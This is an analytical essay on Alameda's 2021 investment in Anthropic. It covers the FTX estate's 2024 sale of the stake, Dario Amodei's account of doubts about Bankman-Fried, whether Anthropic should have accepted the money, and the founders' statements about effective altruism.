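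Grigera Naón makes a different mistake in *Fortune*, stating that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion on Anthropic shares in the bankruptcy sale. All the buyers together spent that amount. Jane Street spent about $100 million, which would have bought about 3.3 million old shares, worth about $3.2 billion at the first day's close if it kept them all. ATIC's shares would have been worth about $16 billion.

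### Bankman-Fried's complaint

Grigera Naón does not detail Bankman-Fried's reasons for criticizing the administrators who sold the shares, but Bankman-Fried could use the numbers to make a stronger case than a general complaint about bad timing.

At the first-day close, the stake was worth nearly four times the $11.3 billion that FTX had owed its customers in ordinary currency in June 2022. The estate could have sold only part of the stake. It had told the court that it wanted the flexibility to sell in portions, and it had reportedly just raised nearly $1 billion by selling its holdings in a bitcoin fund. If it had kept a tenth of the Anthropic shares, it would have received about $134 million less in 2024 and owned stock worth $4.3 billion in November 2026, more than three times what it received for the entire stake.

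The investment's success does not lessen Sam Bankman-Fried's guilt. He had no right to use customers' money for it, and customers would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed. He also had no part in the decisions that made the stake so valuable after 2022.

As a criticism of Ray, the complaint depends heavily on hindsight. In March 2024 sophisticated investors were willing to pay $30 a share, and they would have competed to pay more if they had thought a tenth of a share was likely to reach $97. Customers had by then been unable to withdraw their money for 16 months, and the estate had told them it expected to repay them in full, partly with the proceeds of the Anthropic sale. Keeping the shares would have made them wait longer while their money stayed in a single young company, in an industry where valuations could collapse as FTX's had.

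Keeping a tenth of the shares would have been a much smaller gamble, so the criticism is more reasonable here. The fairest approach would have been to let creditors choose between cash and shares, so that only those willing to take the risk did so. Letting the objectors bid with their claims, as they requested, would have allowed something similar. Offering the choice to FTX's customers in general would have been difficult, because Anthropic could refuse transfers of its stock and was unlikely to welcome many new shareholders. It might have been practical for a few large creditors bidding together.

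## What Anthropic said, and the dispute over taking the money

Bankman-Fried blames the administrators for selling the shares too soon. Anthropic's critics question whether the company should have taken his money at all. The answer depends a good deal on what Anthropic's founders thought of him in 2021, and the best evidence of that is two sentences in a profile of Dario Amodei published almost four years after the payment.

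### What Anthropic has said since the collapse

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, outsiders had to guess at the terms of the investment. Some emerged in 2024, when the estate sold the stake, but they came from court papers and unnamed people who spoke to CNBC.

Two long profiles based on interviews with Amodei followed in 2025. Bloomberg Businessweek mentions FTX once, in parentheses, while explaining why effective altruism "fell out of favor". It notes that Bankman-Fried's company had invested in Anthropic and sold its stake in bankruptcy, but it includes no comment from Amodei on the subject. The profile in the technology newsletter Big Technology (2025) draws on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. In it, Amodei gave the explanation that people have since repeated online.

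Anthropic filed a prospectus for its public offering on 26 October 2026. The cover doesn't mention FTX, but there was no particular reason to, since the FTX estate had sold its Anthropic shares two years earlier.

Bankman-Fried, who is serving a 25-year sentence, then gave his prison interview to *The New York Times*. Grigera Naón's article about it came out three days before trading began and includes no comment from Anthropic. The lack of comment is weak evidence that the company was avoiding the subject, because US securities rules discourage companies from talking to the press during an offering.

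### Amodei's account

Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried expected AI to advance quickly and was interested in safety, which made him a good fit as an investor. But Amodei had seen enough "red flags" to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Amodei said Bankman-Fried's behavior was "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever imagined".

Only that last remark is certainly in Amodei's own words. The newsletter paraphrased the rest, including "red flags". Amodei may have used that phrase, or the journalist may have used it to sum up a general unease he described.

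The profile doesn't say what the flags were. A reputation for taking wild risks would be a good reason to keep Bankman-Fried off a board, but weak evidence that he was spending other people's money. A reputation for lying would be a reason to doubt whatever he said about his finances. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had begun warning effective altruism leaders in 2018 about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Amodei knew people in those circles, but that doesn't show the warnings reached him.

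It is also unclear when Amodei became suspicious, because the profile gives no dates. He left OpenAI in December 2020 and met Bankman-Fried soon afterward, so they had known each other for ten months at most when Alameda paid in October 2021. The payment bought a SAFE, which carried no votes anyway, and the two sides were still amending its purchase agreement in April 2022. Amodei may have had doubts before the payment and taken the money anyway, or he may have developed them the following winter, when he already had the money and restricting the shares was one of the few precautions left. The usual criticism assumes that the doubts came first, which is the more natural reading of the profile.

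There is good independent evidence that the shares had no votes, but Amodei's explanation for this is harder to check. Google and Amazon also hold non-voting shares, and nobody takes that as a sign that he suspected them of wrongdoing. He had led model development at OpenAI without controlling when the company released its models or whom it employed, so he had a reason to keep votes from any large investor.

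Amodei's claim that he sensed something was wrong also makes him look good. However, it raises the awkward question of why he went ahead, and someone inventing a convenient story would have done better to say he had noticed nothing. His account is probably true in outline, though he may now remember more distrust than he felt before the fraud came out.

### Should the doubts have stopped the deal?

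The criticism starts from Amodei's own account. If he distrusted Bankman-Fried enough to deny him a vote, he had reason to ask where the $500 million was coming from, or to refuse it. Withholding votes limited what Bankman-Fried could do to Anthropic, but it did nothing to protect FTX's customers, whose money Alameda was very probably spending.

Withholding voting rights also did not limit what Bankman-Fried gained from the association. Anthropic's April 2022 announcement named him as the lead investor and expressed no reservations about him. Funding a laboratory devoted to safety was respectable, and he was then asking the public to trust him with its savings. However, companies normally name their lead investor, and there is no evidence that anyone trusted FTX because of Anthropic.

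Other remarks by Amodei strengthen the criticism. Discussing his departure from OpenAI, he told Big Technology that the leaders of a company "have to be trustworthy people" and that anyone who works for a dishonest one is "just contributing to something bad". He told Bloomberg Businessweek that he and his co-founders had "wanted to work with people we trusted". He was talking about bosses and colleagues, not shareholders without a vote. Still, if character matters so much in the person who runs a company, it would be odd if it didn't matter at all in whoever supplies most of its money.

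Amodei's reply, which is only implicit, is that he never imagined anything as bad as what Bankman-Fried had done. This is a fair point, because most people who seem unreliable are not stealing, and a founder who turned away every investor he doubted would struggle to raise money. The replies that follow are inferences from the public record of the deal and the fraud, not ones Amodei makes in the profile.

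Professional investors also missed the fraud. They valued FTX at about $32 billion in 2022, after Alameda had paid Anthropic, and they had more reason than Anthropic to examine the business because they would lose their money if it failed. This is decent evidence that the fraud was hard to see from outside. But it only partly helps Amodei, because he says he saw warning signs. The claim that nobody could have known is compatible with his account only if those signs pointed to something other than fraud.

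A second reply is that checking the source of the money would probably have failed. Easton traced the money through several Alameda accounts on its way to Anthropic. The last transfer would have looked like a payment from the venture arm of a successful trading firm with a famously rich owner. If Anthropic had asked for a written promise that the money belonged to Alameda, Bankman-Fried would very likely have given one, since FTX had given its customers false promises about their deposits. To learn the truth, Anthropic would have needed Alameda's bank records and FTX's internal ledgers, which investors don't usually show to startups. US rules on checking where money comes from also apply mainly to banks, not to companies selling their own shares.

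Bankman-Fried owned both an exchange that held customers' money and Alameda, which traded on that exchange. This was public, so Anthropic had good reason to ask whether the exchange lent to Alameda. Audited accounts for Alameda might have helped answer this, and a refusal to provide any would have been informative. The profile doesn't say whether Anthropic asked for them.

So the criticism is strongest as a point about procedure. Someone who doubts an investor's character should check more carefully than usual, even if they will probably find nothing. If Anthropic did ask and received false answers, most of this criticism fails. If it didn't ask, it is only partly excused because Bankman-Fried would have lied.

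Refusing the money would also have been expensive for a company that needed far more than its Series A to train large models. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive and early Anthropic investor, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the accepted view at the time was that the company "wouldn't be able to raise the money" to grow. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalled discussions about relying on philanthropy and about becoming a nonprofit. He and Amodei thought becoming a nonprofit was probably a bad idea.

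People who believe the world is safer with a cautious company among the leading AI developers can count Anthropic's survival as a benefit of the deal. This reasoning explains Anthropic's decision better than it justifies it. A company that badly needs money has a motive not to look closely at the investor. Anthropic would get the benefit, while much of the risk would fall on FTX's depositors, who had no say.

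Refusing the money also probably would not have protected the deposits. Grigera Naón notes that Bankman-Fried was using customers' money for many other bets and for political donations at the time. He would probably have spent the $500 million on something else, and few of his other purchases could have done as well. But this argument is too broad, because it would excuse almost anyone who took money from him.

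The last reply is that Anthropic gave Alameda shares in return, which the estate later sold at a profit to help repay creditors. If Anthropic had returned the $500 million in November 2022 and taken back the shares, creditors would have been about $840 million worse off. This is a convincing defense of keeping the money after the collapse, but not of accepting it in October 2021, when Anthropic had no product and nobody could know that its shares would rise. If Anthropic had failed, customers would have been left with worthless stock.

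### Candor about effective altruism

A related charge is that Anthropic's founders have understated their ties to effective altruism. In a March 2025 *Wired* profile of the company, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't identify with the terminology, which seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term".

Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders associated with the effective altruism movement, and had joined Anthropic that January. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that both Amodeis "ran in social circles affiliated with effective altruism" around the time Dario joined OpenAI. According to Big Technology, Bankman-Fried was one of several effective altruists who invested in Anthropic in its early years, when the company and the movement were close.

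By 2025, the founders had an obvious motive to keep their distance. Bankman-Fried had been one of the best-known effective altruists, and his conviction had damaged the movement's reputation. Investors, customers and politicians might have been warier of a company they associated with him.

Some effective altruists were unhappy with how Anthropic described the relationship. In an online discussion, one participant saw the company's statements as a sign of low integrity and argued that people should not excuse this, especially in leaders who may come to hold great power. Another was surprised that people had expected anything else, because executives of companies worth $61.5 billion nearly always talk this way in official statements. That is probably true, but it is a weak defense of a company that had advertised "AI that you can trust" on billboards around San Francisco.

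A better defense is that effective altruism has no clear boundary. Someone can share many of its concerns, take money from its donors and marry one of its leading figures without calling herself an effective altruist. In 2025, Daniela Amodei was describing her own identity, not the people she had associated with several years earlier. Anthropic also did not hide its early backers, since its 2022 announcement named both Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn.

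This defense works for her statement that she did not identify with the term. It works less well for "not the expert", which could suggest that she had barely come across the movement. Her answer may have been literally true, but the critics are right that it gave a misleading impression of Anthropic's history. It is not evidence that Anthropic concealed anything about FTX.

The same discussion turned to whether a sincere commitment to a good cause protects people against the temptations of money and power. One participant thought people should assume the protection is weak, like that of a flu vaccine, until experience proves otherwise, and pointed out that several effective altruists besides Bankman-Fried had taken part in the FTX scandal. Another replied that the same group would probably have behaved very differently under a more honest leader. The first participant preferred the old safeguard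 of watching how people behave over many years with smaller amounts of power before trusting them with more. When Alameda paid Anthropic, Bankman-Fried was 29 and Amodei had known him for less than a year.
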